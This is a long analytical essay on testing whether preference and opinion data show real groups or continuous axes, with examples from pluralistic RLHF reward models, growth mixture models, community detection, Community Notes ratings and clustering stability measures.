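Its weakness is that each group's reward model learns only from that group's choices. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments, in which a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. Although the method was intended to protect minorities, it served smaller minorities worse, and the minority needed a share of about 20% before its results came close to the majority's.

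Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the groups share part of the reward model. They estimate a common set of traits from all annotators' choices, and estimate how much weight each group gives to each trait from that group's choices alone. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's. However, they assume that the developer already knows which group each annotator belongs to, so their results are not evidence that clustering finds the right groups.

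### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assign the hidden type to each comparison and let the shares of the types vary with the prompt:

P(A preferred to B | prompt x) = Σ_c π_c(x) · σ(r_c(x, A) − r_c(x, B))

The components are small additions, or *heads*, on top of an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters. A separate network, the *router*, sets their weights based on the request, without using the annotator's identity. It might give most of the weight to a component that rewards creativity when the request is for a poem, and to one that rewards accuracy when the question is about medicine.

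Shen and colleagues justify MiCRo's design with a proof that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when groups differ, compared with a model that is given the group each comparison came from. A mixture without that information has to average over the groups, so the same limit applies to it. To do better, the system needs some information about what a particular user wants. MiCRo gets this in a second stage, when the researchers retrain the router on 50 examples per criterion, with the criterion stated in the prompt.

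The training data came from two datasets in which each answer is rated on several criteria. HelpSteer2 has five, including helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, including clarity, creativity and humour. For each criterion, Shen and colleagues labelled the higher-rated answer as "chosen", then mixed the labelled pairs from all the criteria. The same two answers could appear twice with opposite labels if one was clearer and the other more creative.

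After the first stage, the best head for each criterion predicted an average of 92.1% of choices on RPR, compared with 65.9% for a single reward function. On HelpSteer2, the averages were 81.1% and 76.3%. These comparisons overstate the mixture's advantage because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of several heads for each criterion, while a single reward function has only one. The best heads of a mixture with fixed weights were picked the same way, and MiCRo outperformed them by a relative 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2.

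In the second stage, the router has to choose the weights itself.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward function | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The gain is largest in the first row, where the researchers built contradictory labels into the training data. In the last row, the heads learned from a large collection drawn from many existing preference datasets, and the gain over a single reward function is only about 1 percentage point, or roughly 7 of the 699 test comparisons.

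Shen and colleagues set the number of heads, k, by hand. They used 10 for RPR and 5 for HelpSteer2, close to the number of criteria in each dataset. When they varied k, too few heads reduced accuracy. Extra heads did little harm in the first stage but made the router harder to train. Once k is large enough, accuracy is therefore of little use for estimating the true number of types.

The heads learned different things. One predicted every test choice about clarity but only a third of those about creativity, while another predicted 28% of the clarity choices and 90% of the creativity choices. But these differences are between criteria, and the researchers put them into the data when they built the pairs. An annotator who rated one answer higher for clarity and the other higher for creativity would have contributed to both heads. Shen and colleagues call the components "subpopulations", but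 the mixture model's better predictions are no evidence that the components correspond to groups of people.

### Clustering the annotators of Reddit summaries

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used annotator identity, working with a dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts in which each annotator has an ID. Their algorithm, adopted from earlier work by Park and colleagues, is a simplified form of EM. It assigns each annotator wholly to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that annotator's choices, and fits one reward model to each cluster.

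In the experiment, they trained a language model together with each worker's *embedding*, a list of 8 or 16 numbers that summarises the worker's preferences. They then divided 21 workers into two groups by their 16-number embeddings and trained a reward model for each group. They gave no criterion for choosing the number of groups.

The reward model for all 21 workers picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test comparisons. The models for the two groups scored 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the better group model predicted these workers' preferences poorly. The researchers reported no margin of error and did not try dividing the workers at random to see whether any two groups of this size would produce similar gains.

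The similarities between workers are also weak evidence. With 8-number embeddings, Shashidhar and colleagues highlight pairs with similarities of 0.80 and −0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and we would expect about two of them to have a similarity beyond ±0.8 if the embeddings were random. With 16-number embeddings, the researchers highlight different pairs, and the strongest similarity they mention is 0.45, although real groups of people should not depend on the embedding length.

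The researchers knew who made each choice, so their design, unlike MiCRo's, could in principle have found lasting differences between people, but the reported results don't establish that it did.

### A position for each annotator

A developer can also skip the groups and estimate a separate position for every person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, describe each answer by a list of features φ and each person by a list of weights θ_i, so that

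r_i(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ_i

The weights can vary continuously across the population, so the analyst does not have to choose k. The model is similar to the axis in Community Notes, but has as many dimensions as features. To place a new person, the system uses a small set of that person's choices to predict the next one. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but not a name or an account.

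Sun and colleagues argue that choices alone are not enough for this. Suppose there is one feature, and every comparison is between an answer that has it and one that doesn't. The choices of a person with a weight of 1 average 0.46 on the scale from −1 to +1, and those of a person with a weight of 4 average 0.96. The second weight is four times the first, but the average is only about twice as large. The model they analyse estimates the weight by multiplying the average by a fixed number. If that number is right for the first person, the model predicts that the second will choose the answer with the feature 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%.

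Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and report that this improved predictions on simulated and real decisions. Response times may well be useful when each person has answered only a few questions. But the proof covers a simple one-layer model, and they go too far in calling adaptation from choices "fundamentally impossible". Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on one person's choices would recover that person's weights if the choices were numerous and varied enough.

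Such a model predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier ones, so good predictions would show that individuals differ in lasting ways. We could conclude that people form groups only if the estimated positions also fell into clusters with few people in between.

### What a component represents

Careless annotators can also produce a separate component in a mixture model. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the better answer with probability 0.9 and the other 20% click at random. Overall, 82% of choices favour the better answer. If all annotators were equally reliable, two choices by the same person would both favour the better answer or both favour the worse one 70% of the time, but here they do so 76% of the time. This lasting difference in reliability shows up in repeated choices, so the model will fit two types, although nobody disagrees about which answer is better.

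*PEBS* (2026) models such differences between raters separately and names a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene as the classic mixture of this kind. Dawid and Skene used EM to estimate each rater's error rates together with the correct answers. Their method assumes that every item has one correct answer, so it can make the opposite mistake of treating a preference as an error. If 80% of annotators prefer cautious answers and 20% consistently prefer direct ones, it will treat the minority as nearly always wrong.

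An analyst can tell these cases apart only by looking beyond the overall accuracy of the predictions.

| What the component may be | What an analyst would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A group of people with lasting preferences | Someone's component on one set of prompts predicts their choices on prompts about other subjects |
| A kind of prompt or a criterion | The same person moves between components when the prompt or the instructions change |
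| Careless annotators | Choices are close to 50-50 even where almost everyone else agrees |
| A habit, such as choosing whichever answer comes first | The component's choices reverse when the answers swap places |

All of these checks except the last require knowing which choices came from the same person. The Reddit summaries make them possible. After Shashidhar and colleagues filtered the data, the training set alone contained about 78,500 choices by 40 workers, an average of nearly 2,000 per worker.

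## Testing whether there is more than one group or axis

Under the *one-group hypothesis*, the responses in a matrix come from a single population with a continuous range of views. Many methods cannot return a single group. Polis always forms at least two groups, and a mixture model with k set to 2 always returns two types. An analyst therefore has to test the hypothesis separately.

### Dividing a population that has no groups

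Suppose each person has a fixed chance of agreeing with any statement, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. If everyone votes on many statements, an algorithm that has to form two groups will split the population close to the middle. The upper group will agree with 75% of statements on average and the lower group with 25%. But a fifth of the population has a chance between 0.4 and 0.6, and people just above the cut vote almost exactly like those just below it, so the averages give a misleading impression of two separate camps.

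These groups would even improve predictions. In a *held-out test*, an analyst fits a model to part of the responses and checks its predictions on the rest. Suppose the model predicts each new vote from the average of the person's group, with agreement counting as 1 and disagreement as 0. With k groups of equal size, the average squared error is

1/6 + 1/(12k²)

This comes to 0.250 for one group, 0.188 for two, 0.176 for three and 0.172 for four. With enough data, the test would keep selecting more groups in a population that has none. The groups predict well because they roughly approximate an axis. A model that used each person's own position on that axis would predict better than any of them, with an error of 0.167. So good predictions can show that people differ in lasting ways without showing that they form distinct groups.

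### Extra types for a population with an unusual shape

A mixture model adds types for a related reason. Two types are enough to mimic the same population if each person answers at most three statements, but four or five answers each require three types (28% of people at 0.89, 44% at 0.50 and 28% at 0.11). In general, k types are enough for up to 2k − 1 answers per person. The number of types that seem necessary therefore grows with the length of the questionnaire, even though the population stays the same.

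Statisticians call this over-extraction and have studied it most in growth mixture models, which psychologists use to look for types of people whose scores change differently over time. These models usually assume that scores within each type follow a bell curve. If the scores in a single population have a long tail on one side, one bell curve fits them badly, and adding a second improves the fit by covering the tail. According to *Mixture class recovery*, Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that a model with several types could look optimal for such data even when there was only one group.

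Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, measured how often this happens. They simulated 500 samples of a single population for each of several shapes and sample sizes, and fitted models with one type and with two. To choose between the models, researchers commonly use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

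BIC = q · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here L is the probability the model gives to the data, q is the model's number of parameters, and n is the number of people. The model with the lower BIC is preferred, and the table shows how often that was the model with two types.

| People in the sample | Bell curve | Mild skew | Stronger skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
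| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

A larger sample fixes the problem if the population follows a true bell curve, but if the population is skewed, it eventually makes the wrong answer almost certain. This is because the penalty for extra parameters grows much more slowly with sample size than the benefit of a slightly better fit. If a second type adds six parameters and improves the fit term by 0.02 per person, the gain at 200 people is 4 and the penalty is 32. At 3,200 people, the gain is 64 and the penalty is 48.

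A more flexible curve that allows for skew and heavy tails reduced the false positives to 0% in all of these conditions. But Guerra-Peña and colleagues simulated only populations with one type, so their study does not show whether the flexible model would find a real second type. Choosing the right curve is also difficult. In the largest skewed samples, a two-type model with a symmetric, heavy-tailed curve had the lowest average BIC of all the models. When they analysed the reading scores of 3,856 American children, the model with the lowest BIC had four, five or six types, depending on the curve.

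*Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) goes further and argues that in many applications there are probably no types to find. The classes a model finds would then stand in for a continuum, which can be a useful simplification but can also mislead. In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén replied to Bauer and Curran's work with new statistical tests, and proposed checking whether the types make sense given other things known about people. His example was whether slow progress in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 predicts dropping out of high school. This is a good check on whether a type is useful, but weaker evidence that it is distinct, because a position on a continuum of mathematics scores could predict dropping out just as well.

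The same caution applies to annotators of chatbot answers. If most care a little about length, a few care a great deal, and the rest fall in between, a mixture of fixed types may need a separate component for those who care most.

### Simulated voters with no communities

To check whether a method reports groups that don't exist, an analyst can run it on *null data*, which are simulated or shuffled responses known to contain no groups. Candellone, van Kesteren and colleagues (2024) did this in *Community detection in bipartite signed networks is highly dependent on parameter choice* for methods that look for communities among people who vote for or against the same items. The version published in *Advances in Complex Systems* in 2025 gives the same conclusions in its abstract.

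They drew the simulated voters' political positions from either one bell curve or two, and did the same for the news stories the voters voted on. This produced four scenarios, half with one community of voters and half with two. They ran each scenario with sparse votes, modelled on a Spanish news-sharing site, and with dense votes, modelled on the US House of Representatives. In the sparse version, 1,000 voters each cast about 60 votes across 4,176 stories.

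Two of the methods first turn the matrix into a network. The link between two voters is positive if they voted the same way more often than they voted in opposite ways, and negative if the reverse. *Community-spinglass* looks for groups with many positive links inside them and few negative ones, and two settings, γ⁺ and γ⁻, control how much each kind of link counts. *SPONGE* must be given the number of groups in advance, and Candellone and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 10.

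They scored the results by the Rand index, the share of all pairs of voters that the method correctly puts together or correctly separates. When two communities existed and votes were sparse, both methods scored above 75%. For two equal communities, that corresponds to placing about 85% of voters correctly. When only one community existed, the results depended on the stories and the settings:

| Data with one true community | Community-spinglass | SPONGE |
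|---|---|---|
| Sparse votes, one kind of story | Correct at the lowest γ⁻ | Over 70%, even with many groups |
| Sparse votes, two kinds of story | Correct at the lowest γ⁻ | Falls sharply as the number of groups rises |
| Dense votes, one kind of story | Good at the lowest γ⁻ | Very poor unless told to find one group |
| Dense votes, two kinds of story | Poor at every setting | Very poor unless told to find one group |

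Candellone and colleagues report Rand indices instead of the percentage of runs with false communities, so the study does not give a false-positive rate. When the voters form one community, splitting off 18% of them gives a score of about 70%, splitting them into two equal halves gives about 50%, and splitting them into ten equal groups gives about 10%.

The rows with two kinds of story matter most for consultations. The voters in them all came from one bell curve, but those slightly to the left of centre voted more often for left-wing stories, and the methods split the voters into communities because of this small difference. A Polis convener who seeds statements from two opposed camps could produce the same effect among participants who mostly hold views between the two. Dense voting did not make the task easier.

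A third method, a stochastic block model, works on the matrix without first building a network of voters. It made the opposite error, missing the communities in the scenarios that had two.

The researchers then applied community-spinglass and SPONGE to real votes. The data from the Spanish site, Menéame, covered votes by 11,628 users on 48,561 stories. Community-spinglass found two communities, of 10,629 and 978 users, at one setting, and three, of about 6,200, 2,900 and 2,300, at another. When SPONGE was set to find two groups, it put all but 37 users in one of them. When it was set to find four, it produced two large groups, of 7,087 and 4,496 users, and two tiny ones. Both large groups corresponded mainly to the community of 10,629 users that community-spinglass had found, so the two methods had divided the users differently. They agreed much better on the largest communities when each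 method found three. The site does not record its users' politics, so nobody knows which division is right.

Votes in the House of Representatives gave a much clearer result. For nearly every year from 1990 to 2022, community-spinglass separated the parties at two of its three values of γ⁻, and SPONGE did so when set to find between two and four groups. The exception for community-spinglass was 2001, when two combinations of settings failed. This may be because much of that year's legislation followed the September 11 attacks and had support from both parties. Evidently, many choices of method can detect strong, lasting camps. But the House has official parties to check the result against, and most consultations have nothing comparable. The study also did not test Polis's own combination of a two-dimensional map and k-means, so it does not show how often Polis finds groups in a population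 that has none.

### A second axis in Community Notes

The corresponding question for an axis model is how many axes the responses support. According to its documentation, X uses only one to avoid overfitting. Andreou and Sirivianos tested that choice by giving each rater and each note a position on a second axis and refitting the base model to 212.9 million public ratings from June 2026. The prediction then includes, for each axis, the product of the rater's position and the note's position.

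The researchers held out 2% of the ratings and measured the model's root-mean-square error in predicting them, on the rating scale from 0 to 1. X replaced the June data with a smaller release before the researchers had finished fitting a model with three axes, so their full comparison uses 55.7 million ratings from July.

| Number of axes | Error, July data (55.7 million ratings) | Error, June data (212.9 million ratings) |
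|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | 0.3759 |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.2936 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.2784 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | – |

The second axis reduced the error in the July data by 6%, about a quarter of the first axis's reduction. The third reduced it by 0.3%, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether that is a real axis or overfitting. They repeated the comparison of one and two axes on five random divisions of the data, and the second axis reduced the error every time. They used the held-out ratings both to measure the error and to decide when to stop training, which tends to make all the errors look slightly too small.

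They then shuffled the rating values at random while keeping the same notes for each rater, which removed any information about raters' viewpoints. The second axis no longer improved prediction, yet the two axes still split the variation in the notes' positions 50/50, compared with 57/43 in the real June data. An analyst who looked only at these shares might think the second axis was as important as the first, even though the data were noise. With three axes, the July data split 36/33/31, which suggests three equally important disagreements, but the third axis adds almost nothing to prediction.

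A second axis could improve predictions without describing a viewpoint, for example by recording only which notes are about COVID or which are contentious. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes about COVID and vaccines and about Ukraine and Russia, and estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other topics. They then fixed those positions, used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half.

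| Removed topic | Error, no axis | Error, one axis | Error, two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis helped more than the first, and randomly shuffling the second positions among raters removed the benefit. This suggests that raters differ in a second way that persists across topics, and it is stronger evidence for this than the ordinary held-out test. The subject of a note cannot explain the result, because the raters' positions came from other subjects. Contentiousness cannot explain it either, because the model has to predict which raters will like a note as well as how much they will disagree.

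It is less certain what that difference is. Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it and notes about immigration and cryptocurrency lie near zero. They present the name as their own interpretation and did not measure anyone's trust in institutions. Raters' positions on this axis also vary with how lenient they are, how extreme they are on the first axis, and which regional or language group X assigns them to. Each of these factors accounts for only a small part of the variation, but any of them could be a partial explanation.

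There is also a mathematical problem with naming the second axis "trust in institutions". Rotating both axes together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the ratings do not determine the directions of the axes. The researchers chose the rotation that puts as much of the notes' variation as possible on the first axis. In the main fit, that direction barely moved when they resampled the notes, but in the fit without COVID and Ukraine it was much less certain. The second axis from that fit correlated only weakly with the main fit's second axis (0.26), and just as strongly with the main fit's first axis. The test on removed topics therefore supports a second viewpoint, but does not show that it is specifically trust in institutions.

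Publication rates also differ greatly along the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that least divided raters on the first axis and kept those with at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest zero on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes far from zero on the second axis get fewer ratings, which itself makes publication less likely. Without the minimum, the rates were 45.8% and 2.7%.

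A two-axis model with the same publication rule would also reject these notes, because their intercepts are low in both fits. The figures therefore do not show that the current model wrongly suppresses them, and some may be less helpful. However, the one-axis model loses the information that raters at one end of the second axis support them. Andreou and Sirivianos want X to model more than one axis, but they leave open how the publication rule should use the second. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more permissive.

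A small number of people also strongly influence where the axes lie. The most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of the ratings and the most active 10% gave 61.5%, for a Gini coefficient of 0.718 (0 means that everyone rates equally often, and 1 that one person does all the rating). A random 2% of ratings comes mostly from these same people, so the second axis may describe heavy raters much better than occasional ones. An analyst could check this by averaging the errors for each rater before averaging across raters.

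### Camps or a gradient

Once an axis has passed these tests, the analyst can ask whether people gather at its ends or fill the space between them. Andreou and Sirivianos used Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which in a large sample is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient combines skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, with kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are. It is 0.33 for a bell curve, 0.556 for an even spread, and 1 when all responses fall on two separate points. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks.

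| Raters included | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.378 | 0.198 |
| At least 20 ratings | 0.488 | 0.260 |
| At least 50 ratings | 0.597 | 0.360 |
| At least 100 ratings | 0.641 | 0.384 |

The active raters form two camps on the first axis, which inferred groups would describe fairly well. They vary gradually along the second axis, so inferred groups would impose a boundary there.

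The coefficient can be wrong in both directions. Skewness raises the score, so a distribution with one peak and a long tail can pass the threshold. Two equal, bell-shaped camps pass it only when their centres are at least about 3.7 standard deviations apart, although their combined distribution has two peaks once the distance exceeds 2. A low score therefore does not rule out overlapping camps. The second axis, however, scores only 0.384, and two such camps with that score would be about 1.8 standard deviations apart and would merge into one peak. An analyst should also plot the positions, as Andreou and Sirivianos did. Their plot shows two lobes on the first axis.

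The rise with activity may come from partisanship among active raters or from the penalty that pulls the scores of people with few ratings towards zero. The analyst could test this by randomly discarding most of the active raters' ratings and refitting the model. If the active raters' two peaks disappear, a lack of data could also be hiding camps among occasional raters.

*The generalized Hausman test for detecting non‐normality in the latent variable distribution* (Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues, 2024) presents a more formal check for yes-or-no answers. The test compares two sets of estimates of the items' properties, one assuming that people's positions follow a bell curve and the other allowing a more flexible shape. In the paper's simulations, it did better than the alternatives under most conditions. A difference between the estimates shows that the bell curve is wrong, but the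 cause could equally be two camps or one lopsided population.

Finding the same groups repeatedly does not prove that there is more than one group. *Exploratory cluster analysis of self-reported adverse events associated with antidepressants* divided 500 patients into two clusters and repeated the analysis on 1,000 resamples. The clusters matched closely from one resample to the next, with an average agreement of 0.916 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But their silhouette score was only 0.219, which means the clusters were barely separated.

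### How far apart the groups must be

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, found that the usual benefit of a larger sample, making a real difference easier to detect, only partly applies to clustering. They simulated groups of known size and distance, measuring the distance between group centres, Δ, in standard deviations. They counted a method as successful when the silhouette reached 0.5, and power is the percentage of simulations in which it did.

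The published version of *Statistical power for cluster analysis* gives these results for k-means with two equal groups:

| People in the sample | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 58% | 82% |
| 20 | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| 40 | 3% | 38% | 97% |
| 80 | 0% | 22% | 98% |
| 160 | 0% | 22% | 100% |

When the groups are a distance of Δ = 3 apart, adding people makes detection less likely. The true silhouette is just below the 0.5 threshold, so small samples sometimes exceed it by chance, while large ones mostly do not. A minority group must be farther from the rest to be detected as reliably. When one group contained 10% of a sample of 160 people, power at Δ = 4 was 59% instead of 100%. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend at least 20 to 30 people per expected group, but only if the groups are far apart. To include 20 members of a 5% minority, a study would need 400 participants.

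An evenly spread population cut in half also passes the 0.5 threshold, so passing it is not reliable evidence of groups. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend methods that allow partial membership, such as mixture models, when groups overlap. One partial-membership method, c-means, had 98% power at Δ = 3 with 160 people. The greater power is useful if the groups exist, but mixture models can also find more groups than there are.

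For voting data, an organiser can translate Δ into a number of answers. Suppose two equal groups take opposite sides on every statement, so that a member of one group agrees with probability p and a member of the other with probability 1 − p. If each person answers m statements and the answers are independent within a group, the distance between the groups' total scores is

Δ = √m · (2p − 1) / √(p(1 − p))

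When the groups split 80% to 20% on each statement, eight answers per person are enough for a distance of 4. A 70% to 30% split requires 21 answers, and a 60% to 40% split requires 96. In Gelauff's open-ended Polis conversations, the median participant cast 27 votes in the first session, which would give a distance of only 2.1 at a 60% to 40% split. An organiser looking for a mild division would therefore do better to get more answers from each participant than to recruit more participants. These figures are optimistic because many real statements do not separate the groups at all.

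### An order for the tests

An analyst can start with null data, which require no new responses. The simplest way to make them is to shuffle each item's answers among the people who answered it. This preserves the blanks and each item's popularity but removes any connection between a person's answers to different items. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times, runs the entire procedure on each shuffled matrix, including the choice of k, and compares the results with the real ones.

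For Polis data, the comparison could begin with the axes of the opinion map. If 1,238 people answered 98 unrelated statements that all varied equally, we would expect the largest axis to capture about 1.7% of the variation by chance. The two axes in Taiwan's Uber consultation captured 22% and 6.2%, so both probably reflect more than chance. Unanswered statements change this benchmark, so shuffling the actual votes would be better than relying on the formula behind the 1.7% figure.

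A single population with a range of views would also show more structure than shuffled data, so that comparison cannot establish that there are separate groups. The analyst also needs a comparison with simulated data in which opinions vary along a continuum. To create these data, the analyst fits one axis to the real responses, draws simulated people's positions on it from a single bell curve, and generates answers for the same cells of the matrix. If Polis's procedure finds three groups with similar silhouette scores in the simulated data, then finding three groups in the real data is no evidence against the one-group hypothesis. Repeating the test with a skewed curve guards against mistaking skew for extra groups.

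The next step is held-out prediction, which should compare two groups with one group, and groups with an axis. If an axis predicts new answers better than any number of groups, the analyst has little reason to report groups. If groups predict at least as well, the analyst can check whether few respondents fall between them. If any stage gives a negative result, the analyst needs to calculate the test's power before concluding that the population is united.

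| Test | What a positive result supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with shuffled answers | People's answers to different items are connected | Whether the connection is a set of groups or a continuum |
| Comparison with a simulated continuum | The groups are clearer than this kind of single population would produce | That no other single population could produce them |
| Held-out prediction | The added group or axis captures a lasting difference | That the groups are distinct, or what the axis means |
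| Check for a gap between groups | Few of the people measured lie in between | Whether those who gave few answers would fill the gap |
| Power calculation | The data could have revealed groups of a given size and distance | Whether smaller or closer groups exist |

The items may also be unable to reveal more than one axis. Andreou and Sirivianos cite 2014 research on legislatures by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, which showed that when parties are strongly polarised, a single axis fits the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues. No test on those votes would recover the other disagreements, because legislators rarely had the chance to vote on them separately.

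## Testing whether the result survives new data, other methods and coordinated raters

Even if an analyst has good evidence that the respondents are not a single population, the groups may not be stable. To check, the analyst can change one thing at a time, repeat the whole analysis and compare the new groups with the old ones. The analyst can change the sample of people or items, the method, the date, or the number of people who answer strategically to influence the result.

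### Measuring how well two groupings agree

Group names are no help in this comparison, because algorithms number their groups arbitrarily and "group 1" in one run may be "group 2" in the next. The *adjusted Rand index* avoids the problem by looking at pairs of people. It counts the pairs that both groupings put together and corrects the count for chance. Amate, Lounissi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance*, give a formula that simplifies to

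ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

Here T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. If P of the N pairs are together in the first grouping and Q in the second, then E = P·Q/N is the value of T expected by chance, and M = (P + Q)/2. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose two runs each divide the same ten people into two groups of five, and two people change places between the runs:

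| | Second run, group A | Second run, group B |
|---|---|---|
| First run, group 1 | 4 people | 1 person |
| First run, group 2 | 1 person | 4 people |

Each group of five contains 10 pairs, so P and Q are both 20. Four people form 6 pairs, so T is 12. Ten people form 45 pairs, so E is 400/45, or 8.9, and the index is (12 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9) = 0.28. The unadjusted Rand index would be higher, at 0.64, but two random divisions into fives would average 0.51 on that scale.

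The adjusted index can hide the loss of a small group. Suppose 1,000 people form groups of 500, 450 and 50, and a second run merges the 50 with the 450. The index is still 0.91, although the smallest group has disappeared. An analyst should therefore also report each group's stability separately.

### Resampling people and items

To test how much the groups depend on who took part, an analyst can draw a random 80% of the participants, rerun the entire procedure on them, including the choice of k, and compare the result with the original grouping of the same people. Repeating this a hundred or more times shows how much the index varies, how often k changes, and which people keep switching groups. If someone switches in 40% of the runs, the analyst has little basis for assigning that person to either group.

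The procedure for statements is the same, using a random 80% of them. Removing all the statements on one subject, or all the convener's seed statements, is also useful for checking whether the groups depend on them. Repeating k-means from different starting points, as Gelauff did, is a weaker test because the votes stay the same.

Random resampling can fail to show that a result depends on a few very active people, because a random 80% sample leaves out all ten of the most active raters only about once in ten million draws. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) ran X's published code on about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, then ran it again after deliberately removing the most active raters.

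Removing just ten people changed the status of 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that the algorithm had rated helpful, or 3%. Another 7,768 notes lost the status "not helpful". When Nudo and colleagues removed 10,000 people, about 0.8% of raters, the overlap between the old and new sets of "not helpful" notes fell to 69%. (The overlap is the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in at least one.)

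The researchers conclude that the system is "structurally unstable". That seems too strong for the first result, since 97% of the helpful notes kept their status, but ten people out of 1.3 million still had remarkable influence. The researchers did not remove an equal number of ratings at random from other people, so some of the change may come from having less data. They also found that the most active raters were more sharply divided between the parties than less active ones, so removing them changes the mix of viewpoints as well as the number of ratings.

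### Stable results that are still artefacts

Resampling measures how much a result varies from sample to sample. It cannot detect an error that is the same in every sample, as in the earlier example of dividing women by height. When opinions are spread evenly along a line, the population has no groups. But if k-means forms two groups in each of two samples of 1,000 people, the two results will typically assign about 99% of people to the same group, which gives an adjusted Rand index of about 0.96.

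The wording of the questions can have the same effect. In the earlier example with three paraphrases of a tax question and one question about parks, every resample of the participants contains the same four questions, so the algorithm always groups people by their views on tax. Dropping one question at a time would not reveal the problem either, because at least two tax questions always remain. The analyst has to recognise that the three questions are paraphrases and count them as one.

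Modelling choices can also produce a stable artefact. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) examines the Community Notes model and argues that it implicitly designates one viewpoint as neutral. The reason is that the ratings don't determine where zero lies on the axis. For any number c,

i_n + f_u · f_n = (i_n + c · f_n) + (f_u − c) · f_n

The left side is the part of the predicted rating that depends on the note. The right side shifts every rater by c along the axis and changes the note's intercept, but the prediction is the same. The penalty on large values determines where the neutral point falls, and according to *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, that is at the raters' average ideology.

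Suppose two camps of raters are at +1 and −1, and a note has an intercept of 0.20 and a factor of 0.4. If three quarters of the raters belong to the camp at +1, the average rater is at +0.5. Moving zero to that point raises the note's intercept to 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40, which is enough for publication under the 2022 threshold, even though no rating has changed. This problem did not arise in the earlier worked examples because they kept the raters' positions fixed. In a real fit the shift may be smaller, because the penalty also applies to the intercepts.

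Every random sample of these raters would have roughly the same three-to-one balance and so the same neutral point. An analyst could look for the problem by giving both camps equal total weight, refitting the model and checking which notes change status.

### Changing the method

There are usually several defensible ways to fill in missing responses, reduce the number of dimensions and form groups. If the groups appear under only one combination of these methods, they probably reflect that combination more than the participants' opinions.

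The most informative way to check how blanks affect the groups is to use people who answered nearly every statement. The analyst first groups them by their full answers, then deletes some answers so that each person has the same pattern of blanks as a less active participant. The analyst then fills the blanks and groups the same people again. A low adjusted Rand index between the two groupings means that the missing answers, or the method of filling them, changed the groups. Polis conversations with short lists of statements suit this check because many participants answered almost every statement. The analyst can also use it to compare Polis's method of filling blanks with alternatives, such as a model fitted only to the recorded votes.

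Amate and colleagues tested how well combinations of five dimension-reduction methods and four clustering methods recovered known groups in 1,165 simulated datasets and 20 real ones. Reducing the data with PCA before k-means, as Polis does, beat k-means on the full data in only 18% to 26% of the simulated datasets and 20% to 35% of the real ones, depending on how many dimensions they kept. On average, PCA lowered the adjusted Rand index by 0.01 to 0.03 in the simulated data and hardly changed it in the real data. These results give little support to the usual argument that PCA makes groups easier to find by removing noise, although PCA rarely did much harm either.

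Other reduction methods made a larger difference, for better or worse. Isomap, which measures distance along chains of neighbouring points, raised the index for k-means from 0.63 to 0.85 in one family of simulated data and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.43 in another. The real datasets covered subjects such as wine, glass and breast tissue, and none contained opinions. The researchers could see which method worked best because these datasets had correct labels, which a convener does not have.

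UMAP and density-based clustering are often suggested as alternatives for opinion data. UMAP is designed to draw a map that places each person near the people most similar to them, but it preserves larger distances less faithfully. Density-based clustering identifies crowded regions separated by emptier space and, unlike k-means, can leave people in the gaps ungrouped. This could suit a consultation in which many participants belong to no opinion group.

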